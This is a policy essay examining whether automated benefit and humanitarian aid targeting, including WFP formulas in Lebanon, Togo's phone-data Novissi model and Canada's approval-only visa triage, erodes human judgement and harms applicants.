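|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas home care | Nurses set the hours | No discretion over hours | State department | About half lost hours, by a lawyer's estimate | Court ban in 2018, then a new algorithm |
| Trelleborg | Caseworkers decided all claims | Software decided about a third of repeat claims by 2020 | Municipality | Fewer staff; most of the gain in speed came earlier | Law allowed it from 2022 |
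| Robodebt | Officers sought real pay records | None in most cases | Department and ministers | Over 470,000 wrong debts | Ended by 2020, money repaid |
| MiDAS | Staff decided fraud cases | None in many cases | State agency | 85–93% of automatic findings wrong | Staff decide again since 2015 |
| South African grant | None, as the grant was new | Little or none | National government | 33% wrongly excluded, by the claimants' figure | Ruled unlawful in 2025, appeal pending |
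| Smart Check | Caseworkers chose whom to investigate | Unchanged | City | No better than caseworkers | Dropped in 2023 |
| SyRI | Inspectors investigated and decided | The same, with software choosing targets | National government | Intrusion on private life | Struck down in 2020 |

The table supports the claim that authorities remove human judgement, but not the explanation in the slippery slope argument. Governments in Arkansas and Australia removed nurses and compliance officers whose work greatly affected the results, and cost seems to explain this better than complacency. None of these systems clearly went through the whole sequence, in which staff stop disagreeing with a tool and managers then end staff review. Trelleborg comes closest to a gradual slide, but it automated the simplest claims, and there is no sign that caseworkers had stopped thinking about the others. In Poland's job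 centres, clerks accepted nearly everything the software produced, but the government abolished the software rather than the clerks' final say.

The evidence better supports the claim that nothing reliably stops the process. Courts, journalists and officials eventually curbed most of the harmful systems, but Michigan's ran for 22 months and Robodebt for more than three years. Arkansas used its algorithm for over two years before the ban, and had a way around the ban within a week. Still, the process can stop early, as it did with the two Dutch systems, which ended before they could take over any decisions. An agency can also reverse it, as Michigan's did.

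The governments behind Robodebt, MiDAS and the South African grant each automated in one step, or very nearly, and none had an acceptable advisory tool that made automation more likely. These cases, though harmful, are therefore not examples of a slippery slope, and they give an agency no reason to think that a tool which only advises its caseworkers will end the same way.

These cases also can't show how often decision support turns into full automation. Researchers and journalists wrote about these systems because they were harmful, innovative or controversial, so we can't use the four failures out of seven to estimate the rate among all benefit systems. A Swedish survey cited by AlgorithmWatch comes closer to a fair sample. In 2019, 8 percent of municipalities used some form of automation, and only one, Trelleborg, used it to make decisions. If all 290 municipalities answered, about 23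 had automated something. However, much of the automation was for routine jobs such as handling invoices, and the survey covers a single year, before the law changed. Another 40 percent of municipalities were planning to automate some administrative work, and learning what happened to their caseworkers would give better evidence than any of the famous cases.

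## How automated humanitarian aid decisions are now

Few humanitarian agencies let advanced AI choose who gets aid. But many have long used simpler statistical formulas, and in some large programmes these determine which families get help before staff have considered them individually.

Some of these systems are already in use, while others are still research. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) reports that social programmes in at least fifty low- and middle-income countries use proxy means tests, which estimate a household's poverty from traits such as its size and housing. That figure comes from a 2018 source and covers social protection generally, so it doesn't show how many humanitarian programmes use the tests. Togo and the Democratic Republic of Congo have used mobile-phone records to select people for cash payments. Aid workers use language models widely, but mostly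 for writing and analysis. *AllotNet* (2026), one of the research systems, models people's moral judgements about how to divide aid, and its developers validated it on a synthetic population rather than on real families.

### Refugee families in Lebanon

WFP and UNHCR together give monthly cash to refugee families in Lebanon. UNHCR collects information about each family at a reception centre and assesses the family's vulnerability at least once a year. To choose families for June to August 2026, the two agencies ran the latest information through a formula. They also gave priority to families in the areas worst hit by the recent fighting and to those facing serious risks to their safety, according to WFP's *2026 Targeting Cycle* (2026), a notice for refugees.

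People set the criteria and priorities, and the budget determined how many families the agencies could help. Moving the cutoff can affect thousands of families at once, but the official who moves it doesn't know which of them have a sick child or an outdated record. The notice doesn't explain what the formula counts or how the agencies combined it with their other priorities, so a family that got nothing can't easily tell whether the reason was its data, its address or a lack of money.

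The agencies sent out the results on 18 June, more than halfway through the first month of a three-month cycle. Families that missed out could appeal in earlier years, but not this time. WFP says that the cycle was short, that far more families were vulnerable than it could afford to help, and that the agencies had used all the available money to select as many families as possible from the start. Vulnerable families who missed out may still get help if more money arrives.

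That reasoning is partly convincing. If the agencies can afford to support 10,000 families and hold back 500 places for appeals that take six weeks, those places stand empty for half the cycle. But an appeal can also correct a mistake without requiring an empty place. If a family's file wrongly lists a working son, staff could correct it and move the family up the queue for any new money. Refugees can still report changes like this to UNHCR, and the agencies reassess families periodically, but refugees can't use the correction to challenge the June decision.

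To keep their aid, families must also confirm their identity with a biometric check within a week of receiving an invitation. If they don't, WFP may suspend the next month's payment. The word "may" would allow someone to consider why a family missed the check, but the family couldn't tell whether a person had decided on the suspension or the system had applied it by default.

A more basic objection is that the families may be too alike for the formula to rank them reliably. *The hidden costs of opaque targeting* (de Soye and Saghir, 2026) cites a 2022 evaluation of the refugee programme, which found that the formula struggled to distinguish between families when about 90 percent of them counted as severely vulnerable. In a hypothetical example, the formula predicts that one family spends $41 a person each month and another spends $42, and the cutoff falls between them. If its predictions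 are typically off by $12, the chance that the first family is really the poorer is only about 52 percent, yet the first family gets three months of cash and the second gets none.

Caseworkers might not do much better, because they would have to make the same fine distinctions and leave out just as many families. An agency could instead give smaller amounts to more people. De Soye and Saghir suggest that some communities would prefer this, and that families often share aid among themselves anyway. Many of the 150 Syrian and Lebanese participants in their 12 focus groups thought selection was inconsistent or a matter of luck. The sample is too small to measure opinion across Lebanon, but both people who received aid and people who didn't made this complaint, so disappointment alone doesn't explain it.

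### An experiment with four methods

WFP has also tested formulas on Lebanese households receiving food parcels under a separate programme. Funding cuts and changed priorities forced it to shrink the programme in January 2024, and the part that evaluators studied went from 58,501 households to 25,160. Baliki, Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Humanitarian Aid in Crisis*, used the cut to compare four ways of choosing who would stay. They randomly divided the households into four equal groups. WFP applied a different method to each and kept the 43 percent of households within each group that ranked as most vulnerable.

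Three of the methods were proxy means tests. One predicted a household's spending, another how well it ate, and the third a combined measure of spending, food and ability to cope. The fourth was a scorecard. WFP and the evaluators asked 28 experts which traits mattered most and turned their answers into points. A household gained 27 points for having no income and 15 if a woman headed it, but lost 27 for owning a car, truck or bus and 11 for owning a microwave.

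The cutoff also depended on people's judgement. WFP wanted to keep the households that spent less than about $71 a person each month, the estimated cost of basic needs. It estimated their share from a national survey, but recipients were poorer than the average Lebanese household, so analysts first dropped the richest quarter of the sample. They had also tried dropping 1, 5, 20 and 50 percent. The resulting estimate of 43 percent seems reasonable, since a separate survey of recipients gave 44 percent.

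The choice of method made a large difference to individual households. Women headed 53 percent of the households the scorecard selected, compared with 25 to 32 percent under the three formulas. For 61 percent of all households, at least one method would have continued aid and at least one would have ended it. Whoever chose the method therefore had more influence over those households than any clerk who later handled their files.

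On average, however, Baliki and colleagues found no consistent differences in food, spending or mental health between the groups assigned to the four methods, counting both people who kept their parcels and those who lost them. WFP gave out the same number of places in each group, and a parcel for two people was worth only about $32, so changing which poor households got one could matter a lot to those households without changing the average much.

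Even the formula designed to find poorly fed households didn't improve the group's diet more than the others did, possibly because it wasn't very accurate. Among households that analysts hadn't used to build the formulas, the spending formula explained about 56 percent of the variation, while the food formula explained only about 13 percent.

The scorecard did worse in other respects. Of the households it cut, 38 percent had below-average wealth for the programme, measured by their possessions, compared with 30 percent under the formulas. Of all the households the scorecard cut, 56 percent appealed, compared with 50 percent of those cut by the spending formula. Baliki and colleagues take this as evidence that formulas identify vulnerable households more precisely. They may be right, but the scorecard was also an algorithm. None of the four groups had caseworkers who could assess a family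 and overrule its score, so the experiment doesn't show whether human judgement would have done better or worse than a formula.

People did review the appeals. About 52 percent of the 32,361 households that lost their aid immediately appealed, or roughly 16,800. By June 2024, WFP had changed its decision in under 1 percent of these cases. It later accepted about another 2 percent, for a total of around 500 at most. So few appeals may have succeeded because the original decisions were mostly right, or because WFP had no money to reverse them. The appeals did provide some information about need. Of the households that would have kept their aid under three of the four methods, 62 percent appealed, compared with 50 percent of those that would have lost it under all four. But because half of the second group also appealed, staff couldn't learn much from an appeal without looking into the family's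 circumstances.

Mistakes here did serious harm. Six months after losing the parcels, households ate less well and relied more on borrowing and skipping meals, and the most vulnerable suffered most. After a year, households were still less satisfied with life. WFP gave 960 randomly chosen households six months' extra aid and notice, but once the aid stopped they were in much the same position as the others. The later results may understate the harm, because 74 percent of the households that lost parcels received emergency cash during the conflict of late 2024.

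Baliki and colleagues recommend combining methods and giving priority to households that several methods identify as vulnerable, an approach WFP has already piloted in Lebanon. This should reduce the number of families who lose food because of one formula's quirks. But it wouldn't give staff any more power to correct a result, and it would make the selection even harder to explain to a family, which de Soye and Saghir consider the most urgent problem.

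### Togo's phone-based payments

Togo's Novissi programme went further and automated nearly the whole process. The government launched it in April 2020, when lockdowns had stopped many people from working. It had no register of poor households, so it used the voter roll, which listed people's occupations. Informal workers in and around the capital could dial in from a basic phone, enter their details and receive about $10 every two weeks by mobile money. Around 510,000 people received payments in this first phase.

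Later that year the government and the charity GiveDirectly extended the programme to poor rural areas, where most people's occupations were little help in identifying the poorest. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe how they chose recipients in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*. They first used wealth estimates from satellite images to find the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative units. They then surveyed 8,915 phone users by phone and matched the answers to records of their phone use. A machine-learning model learned which patterns of use went with poverty and estimated the poverty of every other subscriber.

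There was enough money for 29 percent of people in the eligible areas, so the researchers compared how many of the poorest 29 percent each method would miss.

| Method | Poorest people missed |
|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% |
| Best possible choice of occupations | 59% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% |
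| People who spend least on calls and texts | 68% |
| Random selection | 70% |
| Informal workers, as in the first phase | 78% |

The model did better than anything else the government could have used at the time, with an error rate of 53 percent compared with 70 percent for random selection. The rule from the first phase would have done worse than random selection at reaching the rural poor, but the government had designed it to help city workers who had lost their income.

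These figures depend on an imperfect measure of poverty. The researchers couldn't collect full spending data by phone, so they identified the poor with a proxy means test that explained only about 48 percent of the variation in spending. In a simulation of a national programme with better data, the phone model missed 50 percent of the poorest, while a new proxy means test missed 37 percent. Togo couldn't have used the new test in 2020 because it lacked the household data.

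People could also miss out because they didn't register. Aiken and colleagues estimate that about 40 percent of eligible people tried to register, and that 72 percent of those who tried succeeded, after four attempts on average. If the model then found 47 percent of the poorest, and these steps were independent, only about 14 in 100 of the poorest people would have been paid. The steps do overlap, so this figure is rough, but even a perfect model would have left out most of the people it was meant for. J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data to improve the speed* notes that roughly 15 percent of households had no phone. Among rural adults, 71 percent of men and 33 percent of women owned one in 2018–19. Although the model treated men and women about equally, women who couldn't register were still excluded.

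Pritadrajati (2026) argues in *Can better poverty prediction lead to better social protection?* that good predictions can't help households that are missing from the data, and that people may change their behaviour once they know what counts. If a government uses a phone model repeatedly, for example, people could start making fewer calls before each round of payments. Precision also fell by 10 to 14 percent when the researchers used a model or phone records about 18 months old, which removed most of the model's advantage over choosing recipients by area.

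The government decided that Novissi would help the poorest first, settled on 100 cantons, and required a voter card and a phone. But it kept registration, eligibility and payment fully digital, and nobody assessed applicants individually. The government replaced one automatic rule with a more complicated one, without an earlier stage in which officials received the model's advice and gradually stopped questioning it.

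The Fund for Innovation in Development's *Inside the Togo AI Lab* (2026) describes a government lab of about twenty people that grew out of Novissi and now studies where to put hospitals, how to make roads safer and how to predict harvests. This work uses the same skills more widely, but advice about where to put a hospital doesn't decide whether a particular family gets aid. In 2022, Innovations for Poverty Action (2022), a research charity, agreed to help Togo's national identity agency introduce a social register of people and households. A good register would let Togo use more accurate methods than phone records.

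Togo's main safety-net programme, ASTRE, draws on the experience of Novissi, according to a World Bank project document. allAfrica's *Togo* (2026) reports that ASTRE's 2027 budget is almost nine times its 2026 budget. That makes its selection method much more important, but neither the larger budget nor the link to Novissi establishes that the programme will use phone data to choose recipients.

Cost may decide whether other countries follow. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* compared methods in Bangladesh and Togo and found proxy means tests the most accurate, but phone data were more cost-effective when a programme had little money relative to the number of households it had to screen. Surveying 200,000 households at $5 each, for example, would cost $1 million, which is half of a $2 million budget but 2 percent of a $50 million one. An agency whose funding has just collapsed could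 reasonably accept a less accurate method to have more left to give away.

### Money released by a forecast

In anticipatory action, agencies release money before a disaster happens, when a forecast passes a set threshold. They agree on the threshold, the budget and the activities in advance, so the money goes out without another round of meetings about whether to spend it.

Suppose an early payment programme for a river that floods in some years costs $1 million, and prevents $2.5 million in losses if a flood comes, because families can move their animals and store food. Acting early is worthwhile on average once the chance of a flood is above 40 percent, since 0.4 × $2.5 million is $1 million. The agencies, the government and local organisations agree on that threshold in the dry season. In August the forecast reaches 45 percent and the payments begin. If the forecasts are reliable, no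 flood will follow in 55 percent of such cases, which everyone knew when they signed the plan.

The release of money is formally automated, but the people who gave up that decision did so deliberately, so that they wouldn't wait for certainty and act too late. They can see the threshold and change it before the next season. This is quite different from a caseworker who is supposed to judge each file but has stopped doing so. The errors are also easier to accept. A false alarm sends money to poor families who weren't flooded, and agencies can still respond to a missed flood if they have kept some money for it.

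People could still lose control of a forecast rule. The staff who understood it might leave, or the forecasting centre might change its model so that 40 percent no longer means what it did. Donors might also start to treat a forecast below the threshold as proof that nobody needs help. A plan can guard against these problems by requiring people to review the rule after each season. A flood forecast also can't identify which families should be paid. If the agency chooses them using an unexplained poverty score, setting a sensible flood threshold doesn't improve that score.

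### Language models in aid work

The Humanitarian Leadership Academy found that language models have entered aid work mainly through individual staff, and that most organisations still have no formal AI policy. The share of workers without a policy may be smaller than the share of organisations, because large organisations employ more people and may be more likely to have one. The Academy's figures don't measure how many workers use AI in aid decisions.

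Data Friendly Space, which worked with the Academy on this research, also runs GANNET SituationHub, a tool that retrieves passages from a collection of documents and uses a language model to turn them into an overview of a crisis. A coordinator may use the overview to decide which district gets help first, though the tool doesn't select recipients. *Beyond the algorithm*, by Mahanta and Johnson, gives the organisation's account of how its staff reviewed the output, including several failures.

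After the earthquake in Myanmar in March 2025, the tool took in government propaganda that resembled ordinary crisis news. The Myanmar Information Management Unit noticed it during a manual review, and Data Friendly Space's staff then removed it. Mahanta and Johnson present this as a success for human review, but it was only a partial one, because they also say the propaganda had entered the tool's analysis before anyone caught it. In another case, the tool cited a UNICEF document but took the information from a similar report about Cameroon. A reader who saw the UNICEF citation would have had little reason to check which country the information was about.

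In the Occupied Palestinian Territories, the tool repeatedly treated Gaza and the West Bank as one area, which hid how much worse conditions were in Gaza and misdescribed the West Bank's needs. Analysts corrected the text by hand and then had the system changed to report on each governorate separately. They also had to fix media language in the tool's text that was unsuitable for humanitarian analysis. The organisation sometimes left out the names of particular groups to protect staff and keep access to people in need. Mahanta and Johnson admit that this sacrifices some accuracy, and argue that people should make such a choice knowingly instead of leaving it to the software's instructions.

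These reviewers had expert knowledge, could change the text, and could get engineers to fix recurring problems, so they were far better placed than a caseworker who sees only a name and a score. Still, this is the developer's own account, and it describes reviewers catching propaganda once without reporting how many errors they missed. Mahanta and Johnson recommend closer review for output that affects how agencies divide resources and lighter review for background information. This would save time, but staff need to notice when a background summary starts to affect spending. If a coordinator copies a paragraph from a lightly checked overview into a funding request, it becomes part of an aid decision but may never get the closer review.

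### Pressures on aid agencies

Welfare ministries are short of money too, but humanitarian agencies can lose much of their income in a few months. In 2024 the UN raised 46 percent of the $49.6 billion it said it needed, according to Baliki and colleagues. De Soye and Saghir argue that with its $23 billion appeal for 2026, the UN in effect concedes that two-thirds of people in need will get nothing, and they fear that agencies will increasingly use AI to choose among them. The shortage would leave most of those people out even if staff made the choices. An agency short of money might also move to a simpler tool instead of a more advanced one. Baliki and colleagues point out that a scorecard is usually easier to apply than a proxy means test where there is little survey data.

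Funding cuts threaten review more directly. The people who hear appeals and visit families cost money, and if every place on the aid list is already taken, a manager may see little point in paying them. WFP gave a similar reason for offering no appeals in Lebanon in 2026. Without appeals or visits, the agency learns less about its mistakes, so it has less evidence that review is worth funding.

Staff have less basis for overriding a score when they manage a programme remotely, through local partners and phone calls, as agencies often do where travel is unsafe. They have the record and the score, but they can't notice damp in the house or hear what the neighbours think. The data can also be thin in these places. The survey that WFP used to build its formulas for Lebanese households had no in-person interviews in three governorates because of insecurity, including South Lebanon, on the border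 where fighting escalated in 2024. Local partners could fill some of this gap if they had the authority to correct a result, though they may also face pressure to favour particular families.

Aid recipients also have little political power over the agencies. When Australia stopped assessors from overriding its home-care algorithm, older people and their families could complain to senators, who passed a bill to restore the power, but it hasn't become law. Refugees in Lebanon can't vote there or in the countries that fund WFP. The Lebanese households who lost their parcels can vote in Lebanon, but WFP doesn't answer to the Lebanese parliament. About half of these households appealed, and their trust in aid agencies was still low a year later. An agency may care about that, but nothing forces it to change its formula.

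Donors are a partial substitute because they can demand evaluations and threaten to withdraw money. WFP's experiment in Lebanon was more rigorous than anything Australia published before ending overrides. But donors may be more interested in fraud and costs than in a wrongly excluded family, and a two-year evaluation can't restore the food that family missed.

### Drift, or automation from the start?

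The Lebanese and Togolese programs mostly relied on rules and formulas from the start. When WFP began giving food parcels to Lebanese households in 2020, community groups and the government supplied many of the names, but WFP used survey scores to decide who qualified, and later changed the score. Togo's Novissi program began with an automatic rule based on occupation. For Syrian refugees in Lebanon, a formula replaced home visits. Human contact was lost, but the change resembles the deliberate replacements in Arkansas and Australia more than a slow decline in caseworkers' attention.

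Evidence of drift is stronger for the stage after selection than for selection itself. Refugees in Lebanon used to be able to appeal, but in the summer of 2026 they could not. The formula's role stayed the same, but its results became harder to change, which expanded its authority. This wasn't function creep, because the agencies made the decision openly, gave reasons and limited it to one cycle. If they leave appeals out of later cycles without reconsidering those reasons, a temporary exception will have become the rule, as critics fear.

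Drift from advice to automation is most likely with language models, because agencies still use them mainly for advice and often have no policy on their use. So far, few figures exist on how often staff correct the models' output. To find out whether its staff are becoming less careful, an agency would have to start recording those corrections now, before it comes to rely on the models' summaries.

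## Whether a fully automated aid decision is worse

The last premise of the slippery slope argument is that full automation leaves applicants worse off than real human decisions would. Togo's Novissi programme is a possible counterexample to this premise, which critics often take for granted. According to Innovations for Poverty Action (2021), the programme paid about $23.9 million to 819,972 people in less than a year without assessing them individually. Home visits to that many people during a pandemic would have taken far longer.

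### The case for automation

People in the same situation should get the same result, but caseworkers often reach different ones. *A safety net for all?* (Bergmark and Stranz, 2023) tested this on social assistance in Sweden, the benefit that Trelleborg partly automated. In 2018, about 1,000 staff who assess claims decided the same six invented cases.

| Applicant | Staff who granted aid | Average award (kronor) | Smallest and largest awards |
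|---|---|---|---|
| Single mother of two, at home with the baby | 93% | 4,789 | 434 to 15,050 |
| The same mother, now choosing to work part-time | 19% | 2,575 | 104 to 11,304 |
| Man of 22 who quit his job for a six-month holiday | 14% | 7,884 | 578 to 11,390 |
| Man of 35 with health problems and an expired sick note | 81% | 8,979 | 1,650 to 16,190 |
| Man of 22 who had applied for no jobs, with suspected substance abuse | 53% | 6,814 | 748 to 9,920 |
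| Woman of 18 who had left school and lived with her mother | 74% | 5,382 | 1,000 to 9,340 |

The fifth applicant's chances were roughly even. The extreme awards exaggerate the variation, since most staff gave the single mother an amount much nearer the average. Some of the variation also reflects differences between municipalities, and caseworkers handling a real application could have asked questions. But stricter rules don't seem to have solved the problem. Sweden introduced a national benefit standard in 1998, partly to reduce such differences, yet awards to the single mother varied more in 2018 than in 1994. Software would at least have given her the same amount every time. The Australian government defended its home-care algorithm with a similar argument about regional differences.

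American disability insurance is often cited as another example. Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013), in *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?*, estimated that 23 percent of applicants would get benefits from the most lenient examiner but not from the strictest. Garcia-Gomez, Koning and colleagues (2023), in *Selective exercise of discretion in disability insurance awards*, point out that the share of awards that would change if all examiners were equally strict is about a tenth of that estimate.

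Automation can also be faster, which matters most in an emergency. Christian, Dunsch and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial in flooded villages in Bangladesh and Nepal. Some villages received cash within days of the flood, and others received the same amount 1 to 1.5 months later, according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute. Early payment improved people's food security and psychological well-being. *When aid arrives matters*, from the Harris School of Public Policy, reports that people paid early in Bangladesh also borrowed less and saved more. The groups' results converged once everyone had received the money, so early payment mainly spared people some weeks of hardship.

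The trial compared payment dates and didn't compare software with caseworkers. If staff agree on a list of families before the flood season, they can pay quickly without automating the choice. Speed is an argument for automation only when human review causes the delay. Speed also matters less in some crises than in others. Anticipation Hub's *Acting early, but to what end?* finds that the effects of early cash vary widely by context. In a slow drought, the best time to pay may not be the earliest. Pople, Premand and colleagues (2025) note in *The Earlier the Better?* that poor rural families may sensibly choose to spend more in some seasons than in others.

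Automation might reduce favouritism and bribery too. A village official who chooses the families can favour relatives or demand a share of the grant, and an automatic rule takes away that power. But a clerk can still take a bribe to leave a motorbike off a family's record, so the agency also has to check the data. Favouritism can also occur without corruption. Hansen's *Rule-bending on the frontlines of public service delivery* reports an experiment in which 407 Danish unemployment caseworkers were less likely to penalise clients who seemed motivated or had more work experience, so people with fewer advantages got less leniency.

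Finally, automation can free up money for aid. Suppose 20,000 families apply and reviewing each file costs $15. Without review, the agency saves $300,000, enough to give another 1,000 families $300 each. But those families would all be ones who score as poor under the formula, and a reviewer might have found some poor families who don't.

### What applicants lose

Dutch disability insurance shows how much a reviewer can add to a calculation. The benefit depends on how far a person's earning power has fallen:

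degree of disability = (1 − possible earnings now ÷ earnings before) × 100

After a medical examination, an algorithm searches a database for jobs the person could still do. It can't consider mental capacity or social skills, so an assessor removes unsuitable jobs from the list. The calculation then uses the middle wage of the three best-paid jobs that remain.

In an invented example, a cleaner earned €500 a week before she became ill. The best job matches pay €370, €350, €310 and €300 for the same hours. The middle wage of the top three is €350, so she counts as 30 percent disabled, below the 35 percent she needs to get anything. But the €370 job involves dealing with angry customers, and she has severe anxiety. When the assessor rules it out, the middle wage falls to €310, her degree of disability rises to 38 percent, and she gets €140 a week.

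Garcia-Gomez and colleagues found that such corrections often changed the result. Among low-wage applicants who ended up just above the 35 percent threshold, one in four would have got nothing if the assessor had accepted the algorithm's best-paid matches. Among high-wage applicants, the share was about one in twenty.

The assessors' discretion also made outcomes depend partly on luck. Low-wage people who received partial benefits would have had about a 7 percent chance of losing them with a different, randomly chosen assessor. The study does not show whether assessors were correcting the algorithm's mistakes or softening a rule they thought unfair because it favours people who used to earn more. In the second case, whether they were right depends on whether the rule was fair. Full automation would stop assessors from softening the rule, and the agency would also lose a useful warning, because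 frequent overrides can reveal that a rule is working badly.

Automation can also concentrate mistakes on the same people. Suppose 10,000 families who qualify apply every six months. Caseworkers wrongly refuse 10 percent of them each time, at random, while a formula wrongly refuses only 5 percent, and always the same ones. The formula makes half as many mistakes, but after three rounds it has refused 500 families all three times, while caseworkers have done this to only about ten. Real caseworkers share some prejudices, so their mistakes are less random than this. One correction to the formula could help all 500 families, but somebody has to notice the problem first, and Robodebt and MiDAS harmed thousands of people before officials stopped them.

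### Reasons and humanitarian principles

Explicability means that people can find out how a system reached its result and who is responsible for it. Vinck and Pham argue that communities affected by crises have a legitimate claim to this when automated systems make decisions about them. A family told that a motorbike put it over the eligibility limit can reply that the motorbike was stolen, but a family told only that it is "not eligible" doesn't know what to dispute.

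Humanitarian agencies' principles give them further reasons to want explainable systems. The agencies commit to humanity (protecting life and respecting people's dignity), impartiality (helping according to need alone), neutrality (not taking sides) and independence from political and economic interests. In *Lost in digital translation?*, Devidal complains that these principles are often afterthoughts in humanitarian innovation.

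Suppose a model uses phone records to choose families on both sides of a front line. It selects more families on the government's side because phone coverage is better there. The agency has applied one formula to everyone, but it hasn't given aid according to need, and the rebels may conclude that it has taken sides. If its staff can't explain the selection, they may not notice the problem or be able to answer the accusation. Haas (2025) warns in *How AI learns and what it misses* that blind spots of this kind can undermine all four humanitarian principles, because much of the data behind AI was never designed for humanitarian use.

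Some philosophers reply that a system that can't be explained can still be trustworthy if tests show that it works, just as doctors use some drugs they don't fully understand. But doctors can see whether their patients recover, while aid agencies often never learn what happened to families they refused. A family also can't tell from a good average result whether it was refused by mistake.

A family's claim to be given reasons for an aid decision is separate from any claim to have a person make it. Software that uses a simple formula can list exactly what counted against a family, while a caseworker can refuse the same family with a stock phrase. Automation therefore makes explanations worse only if the agency chooses a model too complex to explain or keeps the reasons secret.

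### Would a perfect algorithm be acceptable?

Software that had every relevant fact and always produced the result the rules intend would not overlook the cleaner's anxiety or refuse the same 500 families every six months. Several of the most serious objections to automation are therefore objections to bad algorithms, and better data or testing could at least partly answer them.

Software that made no mistakes would still apply bad rules. If a ministry excluded everyone without identity papers, the software would reject them all, while a caseworker might quietly accept a letter from a teacher. Applicants might also still want a person to hear them. Hearings are valuable largely because they correct mistakes, which this software would not make, but they also show people that the agency owes them an answer.

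This probably doesn't justify making everyone wait for a person to decide. A hungry family would presumably rather have the right answer today than the same answer in six weeks, after a conversation with a caseworker. A family that gets no aid has more reason to want the conversation, but it can have that after the decision. The objections that would apply even to a perfect algorithm support giving reasons, having someone answer for the result, and letting people challenge the rules, but they don't show that a person has to make the first decision.

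No agency's software is perfect, and an agency can't find out how far its software falls short unless people examine some of the cases.

### Three decisions after a flood

Suppose a relief agency gives $100 to families who have lost their crops in a flood, and its software decides each application at once.

The software approves Nadia's application in under a minute, and she buys food that evening. No person read the application, but it's hard to see what she has lost. If the software was wrong and she didn't qualify, the mistake hurts the agency or another family.

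Suppose the software refuses Joseph aid because his record lists a motorbike, and sends him a message with the reason and a phone number. Two days later he calls and tells an officer that a flood carried the motorbike away, and she corrects the record and pays him. He is probably better off than he would be at an agency where caseworkers take five weeks over every application. But the system relies on refused families to call. If the software wrongly refuses 100 families, 40 of them call and officers correct 36 of the mistakes, 64 families still go without aid. The agency could reduce this number by phoning refused families itself, starting with those just below the cutoff.

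Leila receives a message that she isn't eligible, with no reason or phone number, and nobody at the agency can change the result. If the software is wrong, she has no remedy. Even if it is right, she can't tell whether she narrowly missed out or would never qualify. She is worse off than she would be with a caseworker who had time to consider her case, though she may be no worse off than with one who signs whatever the software produces.

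Full automation is therefore worse in Leila's case but not in Nadia's. In Joseph's case, it depends on how many people manage to use the appeal.

### Automating only approvals

These cases suggest a common compromise, in which software may approve people but only a human may refuse them. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) handles visitor visas this way, and an aid agency could use the same design.

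According to IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), the department began using the software in 2018 for online applications from China and India and extended it to all other countries in January 2022. The software sorts applications by complexity and automatically approves the eligibility of routine ones, such as those from certain people Canada has approved to visit in the past ten years (IRCC, *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications*, 2022). An officer then checks whether the person is admissible, for instance by looking for a criminal record, and makes the final decision.

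IRCC has extended this approach to other programmes, and its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* says the automation has assessed more than 7 million applications. Its *Uses of technology across the department* shows that software can give full approval to some applicants for electronic travel authorisations and an emergency scheme for Ukrainians. None of the tools may refuse an application or recommend refusing one.

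The main objection concerns people whom the software doesn't approve. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, studied the department's impact assessment, which says officers don't see the sorting rules or the software's analysis. But an officer who has to assess someone's eligibility can work out that the software didn't approve it. The department trains officers not to treat this as a reason to refuse. For visitor records, which let people stay longer in Canada, IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* says officers still approve most applications the software leaves to them.

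Officers could still grow more suspicious if they see only the harder cases. Suppose they used to approve 800 of every 1,000 applications. The software now approves the easiest 500, and the officers judge the rest, approving 300 and refusing 200. Their refusal rate has doubled from 20 to 40 percent, although neither the applicants nor the standards have changed, and they may start to expect problems. The department could counter this by giving them some routine applications too, much as the British welfare department mixes a control group into its fraud referrals.

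In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, immigration lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed said that officers tend to look for reasons to refuse files flagged as high-risk. She also cited internal figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary resident application. Her account is plausible, but lawyers mostly see the cases that went badly, and New Canadian Media reports that no independent review has examined whether the newer triage system produces uneven outcomes.

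Past decisions can also affect who gets quick approval. Some of the rules come from machine learning on old applications, so if officers were once too strict with a group, the software may not classify its members' applications as routine. In 2022 a parliamentary committee concluded that racial bias was a factor in low study-permit approval rates for French-speaking Africans. That finding concerned a different programme, but it shows why the department needs to check who ends up in the slower queue.

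Delay can do harm even if the officer eventually approves the application. Das and colleagues also analysed Reddit posts. In one, a pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth, but Canada had already refused them once, and she didn't know whether to apply again now or wait until the next year. The department's assessment rated the system's overall impact as moderate and its effect on people's rights as little or none. The posts can't show that the sorting caused anyone's delay, and only about 160 of roughly 3,200 clearly concerned these visas. Sorting might even shorten the wait for complex cases if officers spend the time they save on them, but that depends on the department keeping enough officers. It has been reducing its staff, though it says this is unrelated to AI.

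Another lawyer told New Canadian Media that applicants have no formal way to challenge how the software sorted them, and the department keeps the rules secret to prevent fraud. The department chose decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple questions, over more complex models partly because the trees are easier to explain. So far that has helped officials more than applicants. The department says applicants it refuses get written reasons and can ask it to reconsider, but those still waiting for a decision have nothing to appeal.

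GiveDirectly, the charity that helped run the rural phase of Novissi, describes a similar arrangement for aid, in which software enrols people quickly and teams on the ground then look for those it missed. This seems a good use of automation in an emergency, provided there is still money for the people the teams find.

A visa office can generally approve every visitor who qualifies, but an aid agency with a fixed budget can't help every family that qualifies. Suppose 1,000 families apply for 600 grants, and 750 of them qualify. The software immediately approves 500 families, of whom 480 qualify. That leaves 100 grants for the other 500 families, of whom 270 qualify, so at least 170 qualifying families get nothing. Even though the software hasn't refused anyone, its approvals have used up most of the money.

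Even perfect selection would have left out 150 families, so the software's 20 mistaken approvals explain only a small part of the shortfall. The difference between the two queues is more unfair. A qualifying family in the fast queue is certain to get a grant, while one in the slow queue has at most a 37 percent chance. The family in the slow queue may be there only because its papers are incomplete, and it may also be the poorer of the two.

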